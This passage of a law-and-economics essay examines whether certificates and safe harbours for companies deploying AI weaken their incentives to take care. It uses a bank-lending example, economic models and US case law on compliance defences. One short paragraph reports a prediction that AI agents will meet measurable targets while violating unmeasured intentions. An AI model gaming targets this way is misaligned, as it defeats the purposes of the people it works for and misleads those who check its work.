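When the duty to call is clear, the bank calls and does nothing more. In the "somewhat uncertain" column, a harmed borrower would always win against a bank that made no check, 60 per cent of the time against one that called, and 10 per cent of the time against one that made both checks. The bank therefore makes both, which is more care than is worthwhile. In the last column, the borrower's chances are 20, 15 and 10 per cent, so care makes too little difference in court for the bank to make any check.

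Ball thinks American tort law is closer to the erratic kind. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they set no precedent, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He also argues that judges and juries without expertise would write the first real standards for AI, in whatever order accidents happened. Hadfield wants an approved overseer to decide, before anyone is hurt, what reasonable care requires.

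But a certificate replaces uncertainty with whatever standard it contains. If the certificate settled the whole question of care and listed only the bank's four rules, a bank that checked no incomes would expect to pay nothing. The bank in the "somewhat uncertain" column read bank statements because it did not know what a court would demand, and certainty would remove that reason. The argument from uncertainty therefore supports certificates with good standards, but a certificate by definition contains no standard for the harms it does not cover.

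### Freeing people for unusual cases

Software could check the interest rate and model version on every loan, leaving loan officers more time for unusual applications. If those checks take a person five minutes per loan, automating them for 10,000 loans would free more than 800 hours, enough for over 3,000 fifteen-minute calls.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division of work for audits of leading AI developers. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a system's configuration. Auditors would periodically examine things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and a serious incident or major release would trigger an extra review.

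But the bank may instead employ fewer loan officers. A certificate doesn't require it to spend the saved hours on care, and an accountant would probably count those hours as the main benefit of automation.

Overseers who hand over routine work can also lose the ability to spot unusual problems. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator delegated more and more certification to Boeing, until the company was certifying 96 per cent of the parts of its own 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. They warn that overseers without independent technical expertise may become "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee. The comparison is imperfect because Boeing had a commercial interest in approving its own aircraft, and software that verifies proofs has no such interest. But a regulator that received only valid loan certificates could lose its expertise in a similar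 way.

### Better evidence for claimants

The call to an employer costs the bank $15 and saves it $45 in expected liability only if every borrower with an unaffordable loan can prove their case. If one in five can, the saving falls to $9, the same as with a legal shield of 0.8, and the bank does not call. A record that let three in five prove their case would raise the saving to $27, which is more than the call costs.

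Saparning makes the most ambitious claims for such records. His proposed licence scores each deployment on risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score must reach its threshold, so strong human control cannot compensate for poor auditability. The licence expires, and an authority can suspend it after an incident. He claims the licence proves due diligence because a permanent file holds the evidence behind the approval.

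The cryptography only stops the issuer from later denying what it signed. A court would still have to decide whether the deployer took reasonable care, and the same file could help either side. It might show that the bank tested its model thoroughly, or that the bank knew about unreliable income data and approved the model anyway.

As with internal investigations, the second possibility gives a company a reason to record less. Issuing certificates automatically for every loan reduces this problem because nobody decides what to record in each case, but someone still chooses what the certificates contain. A receipt containing a fingerprint of the loan file would stop the bank from quietly correcting the borrower's income after a complaint, but Gabbay's zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide the income figure.

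The benefit can also disappear if the certificate carries legal protection. With a shield of 0.8, the $27 saving would fall to $5.40, less than the $9 the bank saved when most borrowers had no proof.

### Protection for finding faults

Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of safe harbour, for auditors and safety researchers. Without it, an auditor might avoid the riskiest systems for fear that a company would sue over a critical report. The protection would apply only to people who test in good faith, disclose what they find responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity and want to avoid cases where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for a harm.

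Lawmakers could extend this idea to deployers by reducing the penalties for a company that finds a fault, reports it promptly and repairs the harm. With a certificate, the bank earns protection on the day of the loan by meeting four rules, and learning more about the loan afterwards can only put that protection at risk. Under a disclosure rule, the bank has no protection until it finds a fault, and documents from its internal investigation then help it qualify. The rule would also cover faults that break no certified constraint, such as the swapped digits.

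If confessing a fault protected a bank from every consequence, the bank might take less care to avoid faults. Lawmakers could limit that risk by reducing only the fines, so that borrowers could still claim compensation, and by refusing protection once a regulator or journalist has found the fault.

Certificates for single decisions could make this kind of disclosure easier. Once the bank found one swapped income figure, it could search its receipts for every other loan that relied on the same data source and contact those borrowers before they missed a payment.

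## The case that it depends on what the certificate excuses

Critics and defenders of certificates mostly argue about proposals that combine a check with an exemption from lawsuits. A third position, from the economics of accident law, separates the two. A check before the decision and liability after the harm can each make up for weaknesses in the other. Letting the check cancel the liability is what does the damage. On this view, the bank's loan certificates could do some good as long as a borrower with an unaffordable loan could still sue.

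### A minimum standard with liability above it

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) considers firms that differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only the distribution of risks across firms.

If the law relies on liability alone, firms with more dangerous activities take more care, as they should. But they still take too little, because some victims never sue and because a firm with $60,000 cannot pay for $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, every firm has to meet the standard, but the regulator has to set the same one for all of them. The best single standard suits the average firm, so it is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

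Now suppose firms must meet the standard and also pay for any harm they cause. The more dangerous firms will do more than the standard requires, because their possible liability makes it worthwhile. The regulator can then set a lower standard, which spares the safest firms some needless expense.

In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and every extra $10 a firm spends on care cuts the chance of an accident by nearly two-thirds. With regulation alone, the best standard is $86.12 of care. With liability as well, the best standard depends on how much of the harm firms expect to pay for.

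| Firm's assets | Chance that a victim sues | Best standard alongside liability | Firms that spend more only because of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last row, liability is too weak to add any care beyond what the standard requires. In the first row, liability accounts for most of the care firms take, and a firm that could cause $100,000 of harm spends about $89 on care, well over the required $70.

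Shavell doesn't model a safe harbour, but his formula can be used to estimate the effect of one. If meeting the $70 standard excused that firm from liability, it would spend only $70, and its chance of an accident would rise from 1 in 7,200 to about 1 in 1,100. The standard would be too low because it was set on the assumption that liability would lead to more care. The regulator could raise it back to $86.12, but would then have all the problems of regulation alone.

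The bank's four rules likewise apply equally to a teacher with one salary and a freelancer with six irregular clients, although the freelancer's income is much easier to get wrong. The bank's staff can see this difference, and liability gives the bank a reason to act on it.

Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms don't. If the danger is greater than firms expect, the standard should be higher, because firms that underestimate a risk also underestimate their liability. In the example, it rises from $70 to $81. If the danger is smaller than they expect, liability alone already produces enough care and no standard is needed. A certifier that has seen hundreds of AI systems fail may well know about dangers that a bank has never encountered, which is a good reason to want certificates even if they excuse no one.

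### Unpredictable courts

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) reach a similar conclusion from a different weakness of liability, firms' uncertainty about what a court will count as reasonable care. They prove a version of the pattern in the earlier table of income checks. Firms that are slightly unsure take too much care, and firms that are very unsure take too little.

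A minimum safety standard can correct the second problem. Suppose a firm thinks a court is equally likely to demand any of five levels of care. Moving from level 3 to level 4 lowers its chance of losing in court from two in five to one in five. Now a regulator makes level 3 the legal minimum, and the firm concludes that no court will demand less. It now gives levels 3, 4 and 5 a one in three chance each, so moving from level 3 to level 4 lowers its chance of losing from two in three to one in three. The extra step is now worth more, so the firm may go beyond the minimum.

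Kolstad and colleagues find that the best minimum is therefore generally lower than the level of care society wants. They also find that a minimum makes things worse if firms were already taking too much care, because it pushes them to take even more.

All of this assumes that a firm can meet the standard and still lose in court. If compliance were a complete defence, the firm at level 3 would have no chance of losing and no reason to move to level 4. Firms would stop at the minimum, which the regulator set at that level because it expected them to exceed it.

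### Disagreement among economists

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, criticizes both models. In the model of Kolstad and colleagues, he notes, a regulator could get the right care from everyone by setting the standard correctly, so the model doesn't explain why anyone should keep liability. Shavell's model does explain it, but only if courts keep failing to raise damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If half of all victims sue, for example, a court could double the damages, and firms would then face the full cost of their harm, up to the limit of their assets. Schmitz shows that with this correction, and with equally wealthy firms, the best policy is either liability or regulation, never both.

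But he finds that using both can be best when some firms are rich and others poor. The standard controls the poor firms, which have little to lose in court, and liability leads many of the rich ones to do more. Companies that use AI seem to differ in this way. A large bank can pay for many bad loans, while a start-up with a few delivery robots could go bankrupt after one accident. The correction to damages is also hard to make, because a court would need to know what share of victims sue, and probably nobody knows that for harms that many people never trace to an AI system.

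Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) offer a more direct challenge in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, arguing that a complete safe harbour is sometimes the best policy. Courts occasionally find safe firms liable by mistake, and that risk may stop a company from releasing a vaccine or building a nuclear plant, even when the public would gain far more from it than the company would. If the government can't subsidise the company, it can have a regulator examine the design in advance and protect the company from liability if the design looks safe.

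If the regulator never approves an unsafe design, approval should remove all liability. If it sometimes does, approval should still remove all liability when the activity is worth having even from an unsafe firm that takes no precautions. Otherwise, approval should only reduce the damages a firm owes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might make sense for vaccines but not for aeroplanes.

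This is a serious argument for some safe harbours, but it applies poorly to the loan certificate. In their model, the regulator's approval carries information about how dangerous the firm is, whereas the bank's certificate carries none about whether the borrower can afford the loan. Their safe harbour is also beneficial because it increases activity, but it leads unsafe firms that are approved by mistake to take fewer precautions. Anyone who wants that trade-off for consumer loans would have to show that fear of lawsuits is keeping banks from making loans of great value to the public.

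Kahn (1994), in *Regulation and Simple Arithmetic*, doubts that regulation could replace liability in American product safety. He argues that the precautions companies take to avoid lawsuits are often at least as strict as those regulators require, and that damages usually exceed regulators' fines. If so, a compliance defence removes the larger of the two incentives. Kahn would rather add regulation to liability, partly because clear rules and expert agencies could make lawsuits cheaper and more consistent.

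### Effort that nobody measures

Shavell, and Kolstad and colleagues, both treat care as a single quantity. But a certificate covers some kinds of care and not others, so it could change how a deployer divides its effort between them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, teachers paid according to their students' test scores may work harder on the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking or writing. Similarly, a homeowner can easily check whether a renovation finished on time, but not whether the builder was helpful and attentive to detail. A bonus for speed would draw the builder's attention away from everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract may be a flat fee, even though speed is valuable and measurable.

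The flat fee works only because they assume the builder will do some good work without a bonus. Many economic models assume that people do nothing they aren't paid for. In that case the bonus would have no unmeasured effort to displace.

The size of the problem depends on how the two tasks affect each other. For an agent who is indifferent to risk, the best reward for a little more of the measured task is

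B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the agent does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the agent does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the reward should be smaller, and can even be zero or negative. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger than the measured task alone would justify.

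Both effects are possible at the bank. If the same loan officers must document the four rules and call employers, more documentation means fewer calls. But if someone must read the application to check the inputs for protected attributes, they may also notice that the income looks wrong. Software that checks the rules automatically takes little staff time, but it also means that nobody reads the application for that check. Certificates for single decisions might therefore weaken both effects, and only field evidence can show how much of each remains.

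To remedy this, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a different job. The bank could make an engineering team responsible for the certificates and judge the team by them, while separate loan officers looked after affordability. That would protect the loan officers' attention, but the bank could still cut their budget to pay for the engineers.

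AI agents may have the same problem as the teachers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that they will meet measurable targets while violating intentions that nobody measured, because the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people check it. The paper concludes that deploying unchecked systems will often be profitable for a company and bad for everyone else. It proposes, among other remedies, making companies liable for rare but very large losses.

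### A worked example with two harms

A small model can put these ideas together. Let *x* be the bank's care over certified harms, such as charging too high a rate, and let *y* be its care over uncertified harms, such as an unaffordable loan. Both run from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). Expected harm is

(1 − x) + 2(1 − y),

so the uncertified harm is potentially twice as large. The bank expects to pay for 40 per cent of all harm, because many borrowers never sue or can't prove their case. Its care costs

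x²/2 + y²/2 + 0.25xy.

The squares mean that each kind of care gets more expensive as the bank does more of it. The last term means that doing more of one kind also makes the other more expensive.

The bank increases each kind of care until a little more would cost as much as it saves in liability. For uncertified care this happens when *y* + 0.25*x* = 0.8, and for certified care when *x* + 0.25*y* = 0.4. Together these give *x* of about 0.21, *y* of about 0.75, and expected harm of about 1.29.

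Now suppose the law requires a certificate, which the bank can get only if *x* is 0.8. This rise in certified care makes uncertified care more expensive, so *y* falls to 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6. Total harm still falls, to 1.0. If the certificate also halves the bank's liability for uncertified harm, the first 0.8 in the equation becomes 0.4, *y* falls to 0.2 and total harm rises to 1.8, far worse than with no certificate.

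The lower half of the table shows the same calculation with the last cost term changed to −0.25xy, so that each kind of care makes the other easier.

| | Certified care (x) | Uncertified care (y) | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The two kinds of care compete** | | | | |
| No certificate | 0.21 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 1.63 |
| Certificate, full liability | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
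| Certificate, half shield | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 2.18 |
| **Each kind makes the other cheaper** | | | | |
| No certificate | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Certificate, full liability | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Certificate, half shield | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

When the two kinds of care compete, the certificate lowers total harm even though uncertified care falls. So evidence that certified companies take less care over uncertified harms is not enough to show that certificates are harmful. In both halves of the table, the shield adds much more harm than the certificate removes. Even a shield smaller than a half can cancel the certificate's gain. About 18 per cent is enough when the two kinds of care compete, and 15 per cent when they help each other.

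Which harms the certificate excuses matters as much as how fully it excuses them. The check keeps *x* at 0.8 whatever the bank would owe for a certified harm, so in this model the law could excuse the bank completely for certified harms without changing either kind of care. Borrowers would lose their compensation, however, and, as Shavell's example shows, an unusually dangerous firm might have done more than the certificate required if it had remained liable. Even so, excusing certified harms is much easier to defend than excusing harms that nobody checked.

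In the example, society also gains almost nothing overall from the certificate when the two kinds of care compete, because it reduces harm by 0.29 but makes the bank spend 0.28 more on care. A requirement of about 0.53 would do better than one of 0.8, because it would reduce uncertified care less.

The certificate can also increase harm even if it doesn't shield the bank from liability. Each unit of certified care prevents one unit of certified harm and, with a competition term of 0.25xy, causes half a unit of uncertified harm. If the term were larger than 0.5xy, the certificate would cause more harm than it prevents. With 0.75xy, for instance, requiring an *x* of 0.8 raises harm from 1.4 to 1.8, while the bank remains liable for the same share as before. Keeping liability in place is therefore not always enough, because the result also depends on how strongly the two kinds of care compete.

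A bank can also protect itself from liability by buying insurance. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models professional firms that use AI and need to convince clients that their staff can still catch its mistakes. A firm can do this by promising to pay for mistakes it misses, because the promise is cheaper for a firm that rarely misses any. In this model, liability makes the certificate believable. Insurance weakens the firm's incentive to maintain its staff's ability to catch mistakes, especially if the insurer charges every firm in the profession the same premium without looking at how it works. An insurer that audits its customers restores part of the incentive.

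### A vendor and its customer

In the worked example, one company makes every decision. In Burnat and Davidson's model of proxy compliance, described earlier, a vendor decides how much to spend on prevention and a deployer decides how closely to monitor the system.

The vendor has two reasons to prevent harm. It pays a penalty if harm occurs and evidence of it appears, and a safer system gives the deployer less reason to monitor, which makes evidence of any remaining harm less likely to appear. Both reasons weaken when switching vendors is expensive, because the deployer then monitors less.

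In their numerical example, prevention of 0.60 would remove the risk completely.

| Setting | Deployer's monitoring | Vendor's prevention | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the last setting, the deployer stops monitoring because the system has become perfectly safe and there is nothing left to find. A study that measured care by hours spent on monitoring would count this as a decline in care. Studies that find less checking after certification also need to show what happened to harm.

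In the equations, the auditability requirement also reduces harm. Removing it from the first setting raises the probability of harm from 0.37 to about 0.51. If the requirement rises from 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale that ends at 1, the vendor prevents all harm, even though switching is still expensive and nobody conducts an independent audit. The vendor never provides more auditability than required, but the requirement makes harm easier to prove, so the vendor prevents more of it to avoid a penalty.

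Liability for the harm itself has a similar effect. In the first setting, a vendor would prevent all harm if it also had to pay about 42 per cent of the cost of any harm, whatever evidence its own system produced. If a certificate then excused the vendor from that payment, the probability of harm would go back to 0.37. The vendor would be as auditable as before, so a customer who looked only at its compliance documents would see no change.

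Strong enough independent audits could make up for the lost liability. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can themselves become a formality when auditors and vendors both benefit from looking rigorous. Such an audit would add little to the vendor's risk of a penalty.

### Conscience and reputation

Neither the worked example nor Burnat and Davidson's model includes conscience. The bank calls an employer only if the call saves it money, and the vendor prevents harm only to avoid paying for it. Both also leave out reputation. Burnat and Davidson's vendor deals with one customer once and has no competitors, so it cannot lose future business by causing harm. Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as illustrative, and the numbers in the worked example are too, so neither set can be used to predict how much a real certificate would change harm.

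The worked example can also include reputation. Suppose the two kinds of care compete, and bad publicity costs the bank a further 20 per cent of any uncertified harm. No certificate can excuse the bank from bad publicity. Harm is then 0.85 without a certificate, 0.2 with a certificate and full liability, and 1.0 with a certificate and the half shield. All three figures are lower than before, but the shield still adds 0.8 to harm, and the bank with the shielded certificate still causes more harm than the bank with none.

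Conscience is harder to add. A loan officer who would feel bad about an unaffordable loan might call the employer whatever the law says. Like reputation, conscience would then reduce harm with or without a shield. But a certificate might change how the loan officer feels, whereas it can't change what a newspaper prints about a ruined borrower. If a valid certificate makes the loan seem like someone else's responsibility, uncertified care could fall even though the bank remains fully liable.

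## How far compliance protects a defendant in existing law

The critics assume that a certificate lowers its holder's expected liability. Whether it does depends on how courts treat a defendant that followed the rules. American courts have decided such cases for more than a century, mostly about trains, medicines and other physical dangers. They usually count compliance in the defendant's favor but let the claim go ahead. Protection comes in four main degrees.

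| Degree | What following the rules does for the defendant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The jury may weigh it along with everything else | A railway that took the legally required precautions at a crossing |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes enough care until the claimant shows otherwise | A manufacturer in Kansas whose product met a safety regulation |
| Affirmative defence | The claim fails if the defendant proves that it met certain conditions | A video website that removed a pirated film after a complaint |
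| Pre-emption or immunity | The claim fails even if the defendant could easily have prevented the harm | The maker of a heart catheter that federal regulators approved after a full review |

*Pre-emption* means that federal law overrides a claim under state law. The phrase "safe harbour" doesn't show which degree of protection applies. Davies notes in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors* that Congress almost never calls a provision a safe harbour, and that judges and officials usually add the label.

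### Compliance as evidence

In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), the US Supreme Court held that a jury could find a railway negligent even if it had taken the precautions that a safety statute required at a crossing. The Court reasoned that lawmakers could not "arbitrarily determine in advance" how much care every crossing would need. Geistfeld's *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014) describes the case as the conventional origin of this rule in American law. Later courts made an exception for crossings with no unusual dangers, where following the statute could be enough.

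*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) applied similar reasoning to industry custom. Two tugs without working radio receivers missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution. This matters for private certificates because a certifier's standard may describe only what its customers already do.

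For products, the most influential summary of the law is section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under it, a product that breaks a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. If the product complies, a court should consider its compliance but may still find it defective.

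The link between compliance and particular risks matters especially for harms that a certificate does not cover. A bank's proof that its interest rate was under 12 per cent is good evidence in a dispute about overcharging, but nearly irrelevant in a dispute about whether the bank misread a customer's income.

These cases mostly concern bodily injury, and negligence law often allows no claim for purely financial loss. A borrower would usually have to rely on lending and consumer statutes, some of which protect lenders more strongly.

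### Presumptions

*The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions* (Schwartz, 1988) lists Kansas, Tennessee and Utah among the states that presume a product safe if it meets government standards. In Kansas, the claimant can overcome the presumption by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. New Jersey's 1987 statute created a similar presumption for warnings approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Michigan went further in 1995 by barring most claims over FDA-approved drugs, but repealed that law in 2023.

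The Kansas test looks much like what a claimant has to prove in any negligence case. Schwartz explains that it makes a bigger difference for products, where the rule is often *strict liability*, which requires the claimant to show only that the product was unreasonably dangerous. The presumption makes the claimant also prove that the company was careless. A deployer that already faces only negligence claims would gain less from the presumption. It would gain more from a proposal Schwartz describes, which would have required "clear and convincing" evidence that the government standard was inadequate.

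A single law can also give different degrees of protection to different risks. Under mortgage rules that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in 2013, a lender had to make a reasonable effort to find out whether a borrower could repay. If a loan met a list of conditions and had a relatively low rate, the lender was conclusively in compliance. If the rate was high, the lender was only presumed to be in compliance, and the borrower could rebut this by showing that, on the information the lender had, the loan left too little to live on. A law on loan certificates could also vary protection by risk.

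### Two kinds of approval

Medical devices show how much an approval's legal weight depends on what the regulator examined. Merrill (2004), in *FDA Regulatory Requirements as Tort Standards*, describes two ways for a new device to reach the American market. Under *premarket approval*, the maker submits clinical trials and the FDA decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Under *510(k) clearance*, the easier route, the maker shows only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one.

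Federal law bars states from adding to the FDA's safety requirements for medical devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance did not block a lawsuit over a faulty pacemaker part. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a clearance, compared with 1,200 on a full approval.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had full FDA approval and burst in a patient's artery. The Court decided that a jury verdict against the design or label would impose an additional state requirement, so federal law pre-empted the claim. Patients can still sue if a maker breaks the FDA's rules.

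A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court reached the opposite result for a drug. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its label, but the Court let her keep her damages. Congress had written no pre-emption clause for prescription drugs, and the maker could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

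The device maker won in *Riegel* and the drug maker lost in *Levine*, largely because Congress had put a clause in the device law that it left out of the drug law. The depth of review can't explain the difference. Merrill, writing before both cases, described clinical trials of new drugs with perhaps 5,000 or even 10,000 patients. He thought lawsuits were easier to justify for cosmetics and most foods, which reach the market without any safety review.

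Wyeth's freedom to strengthen its warning also mattered. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court protected makers of generic drugs from claims over inadequate warnings because federal law required them to copy the original drug's label. A bank with a valid loan certificate is more like Wyeth, because its four rules do not stop it from calling an employer. On this reasoning, following those rules would not prevent a claim.

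Vaccine makers have even stronger protection. Congress barred claims that a vaccine was badly designed, but it created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. None of the AI certification proposals described earlier includes such a fund.

### A clearance that created no safe harbour

In 2022, a California appeal court considered whether 510(k) clearance could protect Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon from a different kind of claim, brought by the state over pelvic mesh implants. Tushnet (2022) explains in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal* that the trial judge found the companies had misstated, minimised or omitted health risks in their instructions and marketing. The judge counted about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each.

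California recognises a safe-harbour defence to claims of unfair business practices. The defence applies only if another law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct (Axelrad, 2022, *Contours of safe harbor defense continue to shift*). AdvaMed (2021), the device makers' trade association, argued in one case that conduct authorised by federal law should qualify even where federal law does not pre-empt the claim.

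The court rejected the defence because the FDA's comparison of the mesh with an older device did not amount to approval of what the company told doctors and patients. For a second device, the company argued that the FDA had permitted its label by reviewing the device and ordering no changes. As Axelrad reports, the court replied that failing to forbid an activity is different from making it lawful. The court removed $42 million in penalties for sales pitches, but the companies still had to pay $302 million, according to the Associated Press (2022).

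A loan certificate has a similar weakness, since nobody has approved the practice of lending to people who cannot afford to repay.

Courts sometimes keep evidence of compliance from the jury. In *Hrymoc v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2023), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that evidence of 510(k) clearance is generally inadmissible in product cases, because the clearance does not establish that a device is safe. But it made an exception for the cases before it, in which the claimants had criticised Ethicon for running no clinical trials. The court thought the juries should have heard that the FDA had cleared the devices without requiring trials, because this helped to explain Ethicon's decision not to run any.

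### Should courts defer more?

Since the 1980s, many lawyers and scholars have argued for a stronger compliance defence. Regulators employ specialists and can compare risks across an industry, whereas a jury sees one injured person and one product. If juries can demand more than the regulator did, a company that sells nationally may face different requirements in every state. A 1991 American Law Institute study warned that too much liability could discourage valuable activities. Some supporters complain that courts are inconsistent, since breaking a regulation usually proves fault but obeying it doesn't disprove fault.

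Schwartz replies that regulations deserve less deference than this argument assumes. Regulators often depend on companies for information, and companies can outspend other participants when rules are written. Standards also go out of date. Writing near the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, Schwartz pointed to cuts in regulators' budgets and to rules that agencies had never issued. If compliance were conclusive, a government that weakened a regulator would also weaken the right to sue. In *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, Schwartz (1997) later defended the American Law Institute's decision to keep treating safety standards as minimums.

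Geistfeld thinks courts can fully respect regulators' decisions and still find a compliant company liable. He uses a standard test of reasonable care, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a product poses two risks and a regulation addresses only the first. A court can accept everything the regulator decided about the first risk and still require another precaution because of the second.

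In the loan example, a $15 call to an employer prevents $45 of expected harm from unaffordable loans. A rule-maker who caps interest rates is not deciding whether banks should make such calls, so a court would not contradict the rule-maker by finding that the bank should have made one.

The result would be different if a regulator had studied employer calls, found that each one cost $60 to prevent $45 of harm, and decided not to require them. A borrower who argued that the bank should have called would then be asking the court to overrule the regulator. Geistfeld thinks compliance should be a complete defence in that situation. But the defence can lapse if the calls become cheaper, or if someone invents a better check or discovers a new risk. Courts presume that the regulator did not consider all the relevant risks, and the defendant has to prove otherwise.

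Geistfeld defends that presumption using the FDA, often considered the strongest case for deference. The FDA regulates products that account for about a quarter of American consumer spending, and in 2007 one of its advisory groups reported that the agency had "serious scientific deficiencies".

A certificate for one decision could mislead a court about how old the underlying rules are. The Restatement allows courts to treat compliance as conclusive in some cases, for instance when a regulation is new, addresses the exact issue in dispute, and resulted from a thorough process. A certificate the bank issued this morning may rest on rules that are years old. The bank also wrote some of those rules itself, and courts have no reason to defer to a defendant's own policy as they would to a regulator's.

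### How a safe harbour moves behaviour

A safe harbour is a rule that promises protection inside a line and leaves everything outside it uncertain. In *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks* (2016), the legal scholar Susan Morse contrasts it with a *sure shipwreck*, a rule that identifies conduct as definitely illegal. In *The Dark Side of Safe Harbors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), she explains that the chance of a penalty jumps from zero to some positive number at the edge of a safe harbour, so behaviour converges there. For example, if the government promises not to question lobbyists who spend up to $10 on a meal for an official, lobbyists will tend to spend exactly $10.

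Legal protection for compliance can move defendants toward the same level of care, lowering it for some and raising it for others. In the earlier example of income checks, a bank facing a somewhat uncertain duty called the employer and read bank statements, while a bank facing erratic courts made no checks. If the law protects any bank that makes the $15 call, both banks will make the call and do no further checks. Expected harm per application then rises from $36 to $45 at the first bank and falls from $90 to $45 at the second.

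Under the ordinary American rule, a company that breaks a safety regulation is usually at fault, but one that obeys it can still lose in court. A regulation becomes a safe harbour when compliance with it is a complete defence.

Safe harbours also have advantages. Cauble (2014), in *Safe Harbors in Tax Law*, explains their functions by comparing them with rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, lets people know in advance what is legal, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves more to be decided afterwards. A safe harbour gives the certainty of a rule in familiar cases and leaves a standard in place for the rest. Morse adds that an agency can write a safe harbour without understanding the whole field, since the agency needs to be confident only about the cases the safe harbour covers.

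That certainty helps some people more than others. In a later essay, Cauble argues that making tax law more rule-like helps taxpayers who study it before they act and disadvantages unsophisticated ones who don't. With AI certificates, a large bank could design its lending around the conditions for protection, while a small credit union might learn of them only after a borrower sued.

### Harm to people outside the line

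Morse (2025) argues in *The Truth About Safe Harbors* that a safe harbour can hurt people who fall outside it, even though it makes nothing illegal. This is most likely when an intermediary, such as an employer or a school, applies the safe harbour to other people.

Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* describes several of Morse's examples, including E-Verify, a federal service that more than a million American employers use to check whether someone may legally work. An employer that uses it avoids penalties even if a worker later turns out to be ineligible. Some employers may therefore reject anyone the database doesn't confirm, including people with a misspelled name who could prove their status with other documents. Checking those documents takes time and training, and the employer gets no extra protection for doing it.

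In 2004, the Texas education agency told school districts that it would not audit them over special education if 8.5 per cent or fewer of their students received it. Over the next decade, the statewide share fell from 11.7 to 8.6 per cent, although federal law entitles every eligible child to these services. Texas dropped the policy after the federal government objected.

Intermediaries can also decide who loses out from compliance. Under a safe harbour for gender equality in college sport, universities could comply by bringing women's share of athletes close to their share of students. Some added women's teams, but some also cut men's wrestling and gymnastics. None of them cut football, which had more powerful supporters.

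Morse thinks a court should strike down a safe harbour if it produces an illegal result that the lawmaker intended or controlled. This test would have covered the Texas policy, but it would not help people who suffer a harm that is legal.

A certificate could affect loan applicants in the same way. Suppose the bank earned protection only when a payroll provider had signed the applicant's income figure. A freelancer with six clients has no payroll provider. The bank could lawfully check the freelancer's invoices by hand, but might find refusing the application cheaper and safer. The certificates for approved loans would not show that refusal.

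### Knowledge and wilful blindness

The critics of SB 813 feared that immunity would discourage companies from looking for harm. American internet law has dealt with a similar problem. In 1991, a court declined to hold the online service CompuServe responsible for a defamatory newsletter that it had not reviewed. In 1995, another court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened what people posted. A service that tried to remove offensive material was therefore worse off than one that ignored it.

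Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most claims over what their users post. *Collateral Censorship* cites decisions that apply this immunity even after someone has told the service about the harmful post. Reviewing posts no longer puts a service's protection at risk, but the service also has no legal duty to act on what it finds. Similarly, the California committee's fleet operator would have kept its immunity even though it knew about the faults in its software.

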